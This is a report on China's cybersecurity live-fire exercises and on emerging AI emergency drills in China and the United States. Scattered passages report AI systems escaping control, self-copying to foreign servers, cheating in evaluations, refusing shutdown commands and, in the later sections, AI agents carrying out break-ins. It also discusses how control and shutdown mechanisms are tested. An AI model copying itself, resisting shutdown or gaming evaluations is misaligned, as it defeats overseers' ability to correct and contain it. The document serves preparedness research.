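A better measure would be the share of flaws that attackers find again in the same organisation a year later. Nie proposed something similar, advising organisations to track what proportion of known problems they had solved, how many they had found themselves and how many had recurred. The police could probably calculate the first and third figures for the whole exercise, since attackers must submit proof of every break-in. They could do the same for detection times. Publishing the totals without naming organisations would reveal little to a foreign hacker and would show whether the exercises work.

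### Defending the score

According to the security firm QiAnXin, companies get about two months' notice that they will have to defend themselves. They then prepare intensively. During the 2020 exercise, QiAnXin alone deployed more than 3,000 specialists, on site and remotely, and served over half of the participating organisations. Although it profits from this rush, the company wrote that concentrating forces, building defenses in a hurry and mobilising every available resource was "obviously not a normal mechanism".

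A three-week round covers about 6% of the year. An organisation that relies on such a rush is ready for less than a quarter of the year, even if it also stays on alert during the two months of preparation, and a real attacker can choose another month.

Some of the preparation lasts, however. Peking University (2021) announced a drill from 18 to 28 May 2021 and asked its units to delete unused accounts, replace weak passwords and repair flaws. Deleted accounts stay deleted after the analysts hired for a drill have left. A drill with fixed dates is therefore a reasonable way to get old systems cleaned up, but a poor way to judge how well an organisation monitors its network in an ordinary week. An unannounced drill would test that everyday monitoring, but organisers would have to accept more risk to working services. Even for its announced drill, the university warned users that websites might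 be unstable.

QiAnXin reported that government bodies sometimes went further and shut down their systems or blocked internet addresses during an exercise, which it called excessive defense. Switching off a server keeps attackers out, but residents cannot use it and the exercise cannot find its flaws, which remain when the server is switched back on. Blocking a large range of addresses also shuts out legitimate users in that range. QiAnXin considered the practice contrary to the principles of the exercise, but did not estimate how common it was.

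Disconnecting is sometimes the right response to a real attack. Computer Weekly's *Pulling the plug* discusses this decision using an attack on the Co-op, a British retailer. An organisation that finds an intruder can watch them to learn more, wait for specialists or disconnect, but waiting gives the intruder time to do damage. A referee therefore cannot treat every outage as cheating, and should consider whether the defender had evidence of an intrusion and would have accepted the same loss of service on an ordinary day.

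Other competitions deny teams points for outages. ISEAGE's *Competition Scoring Guide*, from a cyber defense contest at Iowa State University in the United States, gives 20% of the total score for keeping services running. A program tries to reach every required service every five minutes and awards points for each one that works. If each of the 96 checks in an eight-hour contest counts equally, a team that unplugs everything for two hours misses 24 of them and loses a quarter of the available service points, or 5% of the total score. Teams may still unplug, but doing so helps their score only if the attack would have lost them more points.

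The Chinese rules have moved in the same direction, though without a published penalty for an outage. QiAnXin wrote in 2021 that organisers had made the rules stricter and more detailed each year, and that defenders now had to keep related services running as well as protect the target system. Rounds had also become longer, which discourages shutdowns, because a city can close its permit website for a weekend with little trouble but not for three weeks. The smaller deductions that MaGe reports for a good response further reduce the benefit of hiding. Neither source connects these changes to shutdowns, so the changes may have had other causes.

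The exercises also distort results because defenders know which system matters most. QiAnXin advised banks to set special alarms on the systems they had registered as targets, and advised companies to assess an industrial control system in advance if organisers had selected it. It advised small and medium-sized banks to aim to lose few points or none during the exercise itself. Extra protection for an important system is worthwhile, but a good result there is weaker evidence about the security of the hundreds of unregistered systems. Attackers partly correct for this by entering through a neglected subsidiary or supplier.

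Defenders could also earn points by identifying the exercise's own attackers. In March 2021 QiAnXin described this as an important source of bonus points and recommended planting false accounts, setting up decoy systems and taking control of the attackers' computers. These tactics backfired in one 2020 exercise, when the attackers set up their own decoy, collected passwords from the defenders pursuing them and used the passwords to break in again. Tracing an intruder is a useful skill, but a hospital under attack has more urgent work, and few hospitals have legal authority to hack back. If MaGe is right that since 2021 only the discovery of real hackers earns extra points, the organisers have removed the incentive to trace the exercise's attackers.

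### Technicians and ministers

These exercises can reveal how an organisation's leaders make decisions. A bank's directors, for example, decide whether to pay for repairs, who may disconnect a payment system and whether the security team can give orders to other departments. Before organisations improved their procedures, defenders joked that during an exercise they communicated by shouting and responded to attacks entirely by hand. For this reason, QiAnXin recommended putting a senior executive in charge of a joint team.

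The exercise shows much less about how ministers would act, because the attackers stop before causing damage that would force ministers to make a decision. At most, it measures how soon a minister could learn of an attack. If the operator takes three days to notice an intruder, nobody above it can decide how to respond until then.

Other countries have combined operational exercises with strategic discussions. In November 2019 the organisation that oversees the reliability of North America's power grid held its fifth GridEx exercise, which QiAnXin's magazine summarised for Chinese readers. More than 7,000 people from 526 organisations worked through simulated cyber and physical attacks on utilities, while over 100 executives and officials held a separate tabletop exercise about the same kind of crisis. Australia's power industry held a two-day operational exercise and a strategic discussion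 that month. Neither QiAnXin nor MaGe describes an equivalent for ministers in the Chinese national round. The two parts need not happen at once, but the results of the operational exercise should inform the discussion. If defenders took 14 hours to find an intruder, for instance, ministers should not learn of the attack immediately in their scenario.

### Training attackers and collecting flaws

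A person who learns to break into a Chinese power company can apply the same skill to a foreign one. According to Danowski and Benincasa, the Chinese government uses live-fire exercises, together with hacking contests and rewards for finding flaws, as one of its main ways to improve its cyber capabilities. The 120 exercise and range providers they identified include i-SOON, Sichuan Silence and Integrity Tech. The US government indicted or sanctioned these three between late 2024 and early 2025, alleging that they had supported or had links to hackers who attacked American government and infrastructure networks. Danowski and Benincasa found that all three train security workers through live-fire exercises on cyber ranges. This is evidence that one industry serves both defense and attack, but it does not mean that the other 117 companies work for state hackers.

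The contests are easier to study than the exercises. Cary and Benincasa (2024), in *Capture the (red) flag*, identified 54 recurring hacking competitions in China, many with government sponsors. The police ministry's Wangding Cup attracted more than 35,000 participants in its largest year. The security services can learn new methods by watching skilled contestants attack familiar software, even if no one finds a new flaw.

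A 2018 notice from the CAC and the MPS requires participants to disclose the flaws they find to the police and other relevant departments. Anyone who wants to compete abroad must apply to the MPS. National rules from 2021 extended the collection of flaws to industry. Talbert writes that researchers must report a flaw to MIIT within two days and may not disclose it abroad, but the regulation places the two-day duty on the companies that make the product. Contributors to a separate national database are rewarded with money and preferential contracts. That database belongs to an organisation under the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service.

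The order in which a flaw is reported and repaired matters more than the reporting itself. After the government learns of a flaw in a widely used product, the maker may need weeks to write a repair and its customers may need months to install it. During that time, anyone who knows about the flaw can use it against any customer, in China or elsewhere. The annual cyber exercise uncovers such flaws. QiAnXin reported that attackers in the 2020 exercise found previously unknown flaws in several companies' security products, and that some participants joked that the exercise had mainly tested the equipment meant to protect them.

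No public document shows that state hackers used a flaw from the annual cyber exercise, and the evidence concerns contests instead. Leaked files attributed to i-SOON include a conversation between employees about a request to the Ministry of Public Security for previously unknown flaws discovered at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council, a US research institute, studied the logs and called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry (Insurance Journal, 2025). Lawfare identifies two cases in which hackers exploited flaws soon after someone had presented them at a conference or contest. The targets were Hong Kong pro-democracy groups and Uyghurs, whom the Communist Party regards as threats.

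Talbert argues that China's two grid operators belong to this system too. Talbert disputes official coverage that describes their attack and defense teams as purely defensive, citing researchers at a China Southern Power Grid subsidiary who devised a way to generate attack data for Modbus, an industrial control protocol common on American and European grids. The company has also built a cyber range for rehearsing attacks on a power grid. Other researchers linked to the two operators have studied blackouts in Britain, California and the European Union. Talbert thinks the Chinese military or another authority would probably draw on these teams for an operation against a foreign grid.

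The same facts have a defensive explanation. Modbus is an open protocol that factories and utilities use worldwide, including in China, so a Chinese engineer has good reason to test attacks on it. Any grid operator would want to know why Britain or California lost power. A company can't judge its defenses without people who know how to attack, and Western utilities hire such people too. Talbert therefore makes a stronger case that the ability exists than that anyone intends to use it, since Talbert gives no example of a grid team attacking a foreign network.

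Rules for reporting flaws also have a defensive use, because a government that learns of a flaw early can warn hospitals and banks before criminals exploit it. Lawfare makes a similar point about the Tianfu Cup's shift towards Chinese software. The shift suits a country that wants to depend less on foreign products, and it also helps the security services, whose domestic targets increasingly use Chinese software.

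Joint training with soldiers can also be read both ways. CSET's *Downrange* describes an annual competition in Chengdu that brings together the military, security companies and infrastructure operators. The competition is modeled on Locked Shields, NATO's defense exercise.

Leaked papers about a cyber range called Expedition Cloud are harder to explain as defense. *Critical strike*, by the independent newsletter writer netaskari, published design documents that the Nanjing company Cyberpeace produced around 2021. The client wanted templates for copying the critical infrastructure of China's "major adversaries" in the South China Sea and the Indochina Peninsula, with hidden communication lines for reconnaissance and attack groups. The brief has no letterhead, but netaskari infers from references to the police and a list of staff contacts that the client was the MPS. Benincasa told The Record,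 a cybersecurity news site, that he had never before seen a Chinese range imitate critical infrastructure in this way. If the inference is right, the ministry that runs the national defense exercise also ordered a place to rehearse attacks on China's neighbors, which would give foreign companies a reason to distrust any drill it organized.

### Whether drills improve real responses

Researchers have studied the effects of emergency drills most closely in health care. A 2017 review by Skryabina and colleagues found that health emergency exercises improved participants' knowledge and confidence and exposed gaps in plans. It is harder to show that drills improve the response to a real emergency, because there is seldom a comparison group that did not rehearse, and hospitals that hold many drills may be better run in other ways.

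The bombing of the Manchester Arena in England in May 2017, which killed 22 people, provides mixed evidence on the value of exercises. A later study found that health workers who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared for the attack than colleagues who had not. The police, however, had not fixed a problem exposed by a large exercise a year earlier. In that exercise, the duty officer in the control room was overloaded and failed to alert the other emergency services promptly. On the night of the bombing, another overloaded duty officer did not tell them that the police were treating it as a possible armed attack. Fire crews took more than two hours to reach the arena.

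Exercise Cygnus, Britain's pandemic exercise of October 2016, had a similar result at the national level. About 950 people spent three days rehearsing the response to a severe influenza pandemic. Ministers took part in simulated meetings of the government's crisis committee, so the exercise tested the decisions that Huwang leaves out. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic and drew 22 detailed lessons, including that social care would struggle to look after the patients whom hospitals needed to discharge.

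When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the government had completed work on fewer than half of the lessons from Cygnus, according to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Officials had put some of the work aside to prepare for Britain leaving the European Union without an agreement. Chinese police can summon a manager who leaves a server unrepaired after an exercise, but no British official had comparable power over ministers who postponed the work.

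The scenario also limited what players could learn. Cygnus began several weeks into the outbreak, with the virus already widespread, so the players practised treating the sick and managing large numbers of deaths. They did not practise mass testing or a lockdown, and ministers had to decide on both in 2020 without having rehearsed them.

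## Which AI emergency drills have been ordered, proposed or held?

In 2025, Chinese standard-setters began asking AI companies to rehearse emergencies, but the main public documents don't describe any drill that a Chinese authority or company has held. American organisations have run several exercises about AI crises. The best documented were all tabletop exercises, so participants didn't have to cut off a running AI system or restore a damaged one.

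### How AI entered Chinese emergency planning

Experts and standard-setters addressed AI emergencies before China's national leadership did. In September 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the AI researcher Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, signed an international statement urging governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness. Three months later TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published a draft guide to emergencies in AI services.

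The leadership followed in 2025, as Zhang and colleagues describe. In February, the national overall plan listed AI among the hazards to monitor. In April, Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that China should "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. Soon afterwards, the State Council promised "rapid, effective response" to the risks of new technologies in a white paper on national security.

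Zhang and colleagues conclude from the February plan that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, which they define as events causing at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. The plan is weak evidence for this, because listing AI among many hazards doesn't show how large an AI incident the drafters had in mind. Xi's speech is better evidence that the subject is politically important, because he asked for a complete system of monitoring, warning and response.

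Xi renewed that call in July 2026. That month he attended the World AI Conference, China's biggest AI gathering, for the first time, according to AI Safety in China, the newsletter of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore. Xi did not say in either speech what a company should do when its model goes wrong, a question TC260 had already tried to answer.

### What TC260 asks of AI companies

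TC260 issued the final version of its guide in September 2025. China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) dates it to 15 September, and AI Safety in China dates it to a week later. The guide applies to companies that provide generative AI services, such as chatbots and image generators. It is a practice guideline, which ranks below a national standard, so companies are advised but not legally required to follow it. An AI company that also operates critical information infrastructure must hold drills regardless.

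AI Safety in China's summary of the guide describes three types of incident: harmful or illegal content, damage to data (such as leaks or tampering), and cyberattacks on the service itself. Zhang and colleagues count ten categories, which TC260 took from a general national standard on cybersecurity incidents.

A company grades each incident by the importance of the affected services or data, its business losses and the harm to society. The four grades closely follow those in the government's emergency plans. AI-generated misinformation widespread enough to threaten national security would be "especially major", and a mass leak of sensitive personal data would be "major". The lower two grades are "significant" and "general".

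In a hypothetical example of these steps, a chatbot company's monitoring software raises an alarm because the model has started repeating other users' medical records in its answers. The company's incident response team, which it should have formed and trained in advance, confirms the leak and grades its severity. If thousands of records have leaked, the grade is probably "major". The team activates its plan for that grade, suspends the service and reports to the regulator, while engineers retrain the model without the records. Afterwards the company reviews the incident and updates its manuals and training.

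A company could rehearse this whole sequence, and TC260 lists drills among the preparations, along with staff training and a regularly updated library of tests. AI Safety in China's summary gives no minimum frequency or required form for the drills, so an afternoon's tabletop exercise would probably be enough, as under the Cybersecurity Law.

The guide contains very little about frontier risks, the dangers from the most capable models. It lists an AI that shares hacking techniques as an example of harmful content. According to AI Safety in China, it contains no reference to any other dangerous misuse or to loss of control.

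This omission affects the grading. Suppose an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions) copies itself to a rented server abroad. No service has failed, the company has lost no business and the public has suffered no harm. The incident would probably rank as "general" on the guide's three measures, although the first hours may be the best time to stop it. The national overall plan's exception for extreme events would let officials raise the response level early, but a company that trained its staff only on TC260's grades would teach them to respond more slowly to an escaping agent than to a data leak.

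The main containment measure, suspending the service, also works only if the company runs the model. It cannot stop an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* notes that Chinese developers have increasingly promoted such models, so a realistic drill for many of them would have to begin with thousands of copies already beyond their control.

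AI Safety in China still considers the guide a useful foundation, and with good reason, since a company needs a response team, a duty officer and a known contact at the regulator whether its model leaks records or attacks a bank. A drill based on an ordinary data leak would at least test whether the contact at the regulator responds.

### From the guide to Framework 3.0

Chinese officials have gradually paid more attention to loss of control since then. Around the end of 2025, AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged the risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

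In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to The Standard, the rules require developers to get better at detecting an agent's improper behaviour, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it. A drill could test and time all four abilities. Work has also begun on a mandatory national safety standard for agents, which would have more force than TC260's advice. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance about advanced models that break out of closed test environments and attack real systems.

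TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the annual national cybersecurity week. It prepared the framework with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), an announcement on the state news agency Xinhua's website. The framework covers AI risks and remedies in general and is not an emergency plan. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 appeared in 2024 and 2025.

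The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more urgent in tone than the emergency guide. The committee warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and that dangers in computer networks are spreading to the physical world. It also sees signs that AI systems have begun to improve themselves at an accelerating rate, and calls for vigilance because this could exceed what humans can foresee and control. Preventing loss of control is one of the framework's five principles, and a long appendix covers managing agents.

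OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary on a South Korean news site, compares the rules in that appendix to personnel management. Under these rules, a company gives each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a human must approve high-risk actions. When the company retires an agent, it revokes the agent's credentials and stops any processes still running. The commentary also mentions that the framework discusses real cases of models that cheated in evaluations and refused shutdown commands.

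These rules would help responders in the first hour of an emergency. A company can find out which agent entered a payment system if every agent has an identity, and it can shut that agent out if it can revoke credentials quickly. A drill could test both abilities. Staff might discover, for example, that they can cancel an agent's password in two minutes but have no list of the other agents it has started.

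The framework's legal force is limited. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US research institute, described version 2.0 as non-binding but a possible preview of future standards and regulations. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said on the state television programme *新闻1+1* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory law, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. A company that ignores it may therefore have to explain why after an incident.

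State media coverage touches on emergency preparation only briefly. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, says that companies should improve their internal management and emergency handling so that they can discover, locate and deal with problems. In it, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said that "emergency testing" (应急的测试) should continue throughout a system's life, by which he may have meant rehearsing an emergency response or simply testing at short notice. Li also described combining self-assessment by companies, checks by third parties and spot checks by regulators. If regulators used a spot check to start an unannounced drill, they would correct the main weakness of TC260's guide, which leaves each company to examine itself.

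### A proposal based on developers' safety policies

Zhang and colleagues made the most developed proposal for AI emergency preparation in China. They circulated their paper in November 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* and published it under its present title in June 2026. They say existing Chinese rules concentrate on harmful content and data security, and argue that China could cover catastrophic risks by adding frontier safety policies to its existing emergency system.

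A frontier safety policy commits an AI developer to test its models for dangerous abilities and to apply particular safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. For instance, if tests show that a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer must strengthen its security before release. The American company Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025.

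Zhang and colleagues connect these policies to the four phases of Chinese emergency law. Writing down thresholds and safeguards belongs to prevention and preparedness, because the developer decides in advance what to do. Repeated testing belongs to monitoring and warning, and they compare it to the instruments China's earthquake agency uses to detect tremors. For the response phase, they suggest that companies cut off access to a dangerous model and that the owners of large computing centres suspend the hardware it runs on. The recovery phase would include inquiries that look for causes without punishing the people involved, so that staff speak honestly.

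The proposal would build largely on existing regulation. Providers of public AI services that could influence public opinion must already register with regulators and pass a security assessment before release, and a national standard from April 2025 lists 31 risks for them to check. The paper recommends that this process also require developers to keep a frontier safety policy on file and have their models tested for catastrophic risks, perhaps with the tests that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed.

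There are reasons to doubt how much this would achieve. Zhang and colleagues concede that thresholds work only for dangers that people have foreseen and can measure, and that companies have an incentive to underreport. Companies have also broken voluntary promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty firms promised to publish safety frameworks, but none of the three Chinese signatories has done so. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues see this record as a reason to make the policies compulsory.

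Registration takes place before a model's public release, but the break-outs that Wang Lihong described happen earlier, while developers are still testing, so compulsion would not solve the timing problem. Zhang and colleagues want tests throughout development, but the legal mechanism they propose applies at the end of it.

The plan emphasizes prevention over emergency response, or fire-resistant building codes over fire escapes in its own analogy, and mentions drills only under the recovery phase. AI companies, computing providers and government agencies would hold regular tabletop exercises based on past incidents and near misses, so that staff remember the procedures.

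The thresholds could make drills more useful than this suggests, because they give organisers a ready-made event to put to participants. In a drill set the day before a product launch, organisers could hand a company's executives a test result showing that the model has crossed the threshold for hacking ability. The executives would have to decide whether to delay, who has the authority to do so and who calls the regulator. Without a written threshold, they could spend the whole session arguing about whether the result was bad enough to matter. The exercise would still be limited, because the executives would not face the large financial losses that delaying a real launch might bring.

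### Whether China has held an AI drill

The documents above recommend or propose drills, but none reports that one has been held. Zhang and colleagues, who survey the Chinese rules and voluntary initiatives in detail, do not describe one either. A drill may still have taken place. Provinces do not publish the results of their yearly cybersecurity drills, so one of those could have included an AI scenario without outsiders hearing of it. A company could also have held an AI drill without making it public.

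The closest documented event to an AI emergency drill is a set of national trials that tested how well AI can defend networks. According to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo, 251 teams from 151 organisations took part in tasks such as finding flaws, detecting attacks, reading security logs and spotting suspicious behaviour by AI agents. Spotting such behaviour would help in a loss-of-control emergency. But the trials measured technical skill, and Zerkalo does not mention anyone practising how to grade an incident, warn the public or decide whether to shut down a service.

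Chinese agencies have also had some practice responding to a real but minor AI problem. Early in 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Zhang and colleagues report that regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. CNCERT warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. An industry alliance told organisations to monitor agents in real time and to shut down and trace any that behaved abnormally.

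The episode shows that the agencies can notice a new kind of AI risk and issue warnings and restrictions. It was much easier to handle than a serious emergency would be, because the remedy was to stop using the software. Nobody had to find hidden copies or keep a hospital running in the meantime. Still, it would suit the kind of tabletop exercise that Zhang and colleagues propose, since participants would know the facts and could discuss what they would have done if the agent had resisted.

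### Tabletop exercises in the United States

Government bodies and research institutes in the United States have rehearsed AI crises more openly. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, held a tabletop exercise with industry in June 2024. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, simulated a loss-of-control crisis in Washington in April 2025. RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, has run a series of games called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

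| Organiser | Date | Format | Players | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | June 2024 | One four-hour session | More than 50 experts from government and industry | Security incident involving an AI system |
| Institute for Security and Technology | 8 April 2025 | One workshop | People attending a symposium on new technologies | Possible loss of control at an AI laboratory |
| RAND | June 2025 to April 2026 | Seven two-hour games | Former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers | Foreign influence campaign, then physical attacks on AI infrastructure |

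None of the three touched a real system.

CISA wanted to learn how companies and government should share information when someone attacks an AI system. It held a second, larger exercise in San Francisco in September 2024, with about 150 participants, and used both exercises to prepare a guide to voluntary information sharing, which it published in January 2025. Companies can look up in the guide what to report and to whom. Many exercises never produce such a practical result. But the CISA exercises dealt mainly with attacks on AI systems, much like the cyberattack category in TC260's guide, so they provide little insight into attacks by an AI.

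RAND's seven games were about national decisions, and the players acted as the cabinet-level officials who advise an American president on security. In the scenario, China ran a coordinated influence campaign that exploited Americans' anger about job losses and unsafe AI, and the crisis then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Note-takers recorded each discussion on the same template, which let the researchers look for themes that recurred across the games.

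Players struggled most to work out who was responsible, according to RAND's *Infinite Potential*. Protest, foreign propaganda, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart, and the players could not identify the culprit or choose a response in time. They expected ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber measures to be too weak or too slow. They also noticed that state and local officials might face the crisis first, without good contact with federal agencies or enough knowledge of the systems under attack. China could have the same problem, because the county governments that handle its lowest grade of incident may struggle to recognise the start of an AI emergency.

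RAND's recommendations include writing response playbooks in advance, dividing authority more clearly and improving the government's knowledge of what AI companies are building. Seven games support these recommendations better than one would, but the findings are still the opinions of participants in two-hour sessions. Some participants were RAND's own researchers, and former officials may decide differently from those in office. The scenario also leaves out loss of control, which RAND has analysed separately.

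An exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology came closer to that subject. Players representing bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Later updates added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a hint that China might have achieved AGI. The players had to decide how to respond before they knew whether they faced a real loss of control, a foreign operation or a false alarm.

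This uncertainty is probably the most realistic feature of the exercise. In a cyberattack, an operator can usually assume that a person with a goal is behind it, but these players could not be sure of that. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) concludes that current crisis response methods may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI crises. One participant, Peter Huang, said that no plan or manual existed for such events and doubted that anyone could write one that covered them all. The institute lists the questions the teams debated, such as how to verify intelligence and what response would be proportionate, but does not publish what they decided. Other organisers can therefore reuse the scenario but cannot compare their players' choices with those made in Washington.

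### Planning inside AI companies

AI companies have also been preparing for a disaster, though partly for its political effects. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported on 9 October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely cause was a large cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

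The planners considered both an escaped group of AI agents and a criminal misusing an available model, but much of their work concerned the reaction in Washington. They assumed that Democrats would win the midterm elections and move quickly to restrict AI. They mainly worked to educate members of Congress, hoping to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

Curi's account relies largely on unnamed insiders, and the companies have released no scenarios or results. OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss various possible events, and said it did not treat those events as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's description fits a tabletop exercise. Nothing in Curi's report indicates that the companies practised on working systems or invited hospitals, power companies or emergency services.

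A company needs to prepare for angry questions from legislators, just as a Chinese ministry needs to prepare its first press conference. But executives who rehearse only what to tell Congress about an escaped agent may not know how to stop it.

### Testing the controls themselves

American agencies have recommended something closer to a functional drill. On 16 October 2026 the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable AI systems, which the US government now calls "super intelligence", or SI.

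NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act. The definition separates loss of control from misuse, so a referee could use it to decide which one a drill had simulated. Investigators in a real incident would find it harder to apply, because they would first have to prove that no hidden attacker had told the agent to act.

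Several of the practices involve testing real equipment. Before using controls and monitoring software, operators should have people and AI systems attack them, but should use AI attackers only where a stray action could not harm critical systems. They should also decide in advance when to shut agents down. After an incident, they should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting anything. The Russian technology site iXBT also recommends that organisations test their recovery procedures beforehand.

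A developer that did all this would learn things that a tabletop exercise can't show, such as whether its shutdown command reaches every machine. But the practices remain voluntary, cover only a developer's own training and testing, and don't involve the banks or hospitals that an escaped agent might attack.

The difference between discussing a response and carrying it out already mattered in July 2026, when escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face wanted to analyse the intrusion with AI but found the more tightly restricted American models less useful. It turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, The Standard reports. In a tabletop exercise, a player could have said that the security team was analysing the logs with AI, and the organisers would probably have accepted the answer and moved on.

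## What would a drill for AI misuse have to simulate?

Hacking would be the easiest form of AI misuse to add to China's drills, because the annual cyber exercise already has the networks, defenders and referees. Organisers would give the attackers AI agents and keep most of the rules. Most of the additions would be outside the victim's network. For example, the company that runs the attacker's AI model may be able to see a whole campaign and stop part of it, but no public account of the current exercise mentions a role for AI companies.

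### Giving the attackers AI agents

A bank can defend itself without knowing whether a person or a program is breaking in. Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, writes in *AI is knocking on banks' doors* that banks cannot readily see what attackers tell their AI systems. They can only examine traces such as login records and requests for information. Defenders in the annual cyber exercise already collect such evidence, so referees could check an AI agent's break-in the same way they check a person's.

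A drill for AI misuse would differ mainly in how many organisations one team could attack at once. In Hong Kong's drills, each defender faced about 25 team-hours of attack, because people can work on only a few targets at a time. With AI agents, one team could attack 30 organisations on the same night, and all 30 might call the same regulator. No round of the exercise is known to have tested this scenario.

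Organisers would have to update the attackers' tools often. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the length of hacking tasks that a model can complete by itself. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the faster rate, the length grows nearly sixfold in a year, so a drill team using a year-old model would be a poor substitute for criminals using a current one.

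Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview was the first to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. These were controlled tests, and a real network with alert staff may be harder to attack. Organisers would also need to keep the agents within bounds, which is difficult even for specialists. In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's own tests acted against real people and organisations.

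### How fast recent attackers moved

The first well-documented case is an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Anthropic's coding tool against roughly 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

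Anthropic took ten days to map the operation, closing accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. The figures are the company's own. Chinese organisers are unlikely to build a scenario around a case blamed on their government, but they could use the same pace without naming the attacker.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes one group that went from first access to stealing data in bulk within hours. In another case, the attackers started with a single stolen credential and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later.

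The 2026 breaches at South Korean financial firms are the best evidence of how slowly defenders can react. The first came to light at Shinhan Bank on 30 September. By 4 October the authorities had found the same attacker's internet address at seven firms, according to The Straits Times' *South Korean banks on high alert after wave of cyberattacks*. By 5 November the regulator had counted 40 incidents at 37 firms, with more than 470,000 records leaked and about 1 billion won ($745,000) stolen, according to The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026).

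Shinhan noticed its breach after about 15 and a half hours, Hana Bank after nearly 42 hours and KB Kookmin Bank after almost 68, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks*. Hong Kong's drills each lasted 60 hours, so a drill of that length would have ended before KB Kookmin noticed. A misuse drill has to run for at least three or four days to give the slowest defenders time to notice an attack.

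The extent of AI's role in these attacks is uncertain. In early October the authorities had not definitively established that AI carried them out, according to Mint's *South Korea bank hacks*, and the later incidents may have had other culprits. Many of the weaknesses were ordinary. Inspectors found deficiencies at 130 of 555 financial firms, including missing security updates and no round-the-clock monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026). The annual cyber exercise already gives organisations reason to fix such weaknesses. Two large Korean banks, Woori and NH NongHyup, detected and blocked attempted break-ins.

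### What the present exercise leaves out

Each victim sees the attack on itself, while the provider of the attacker's model may see 30 attacks from one account. South Korea's regulator first told financial firms to check systems that outsiders could reach and to share the attackers' addresses with government agencies, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI hackers target Korea's banks, trigger industrywide security review*. A misuse drill should also include the model's provider, with the staff and monitoring tools it would use in a real case.

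The provider must first notice the attack among many others. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which is more than two a day and includes only cases with enough detail to study. Organisers should therefore hide the drill's attack among minor crimes and harmless but unusual activity. The spies of 2025 claimed to be doing legitimate security testing. The drill's attackers would make the same claim truthfully, so the provider needs someone to call who can confirm it.

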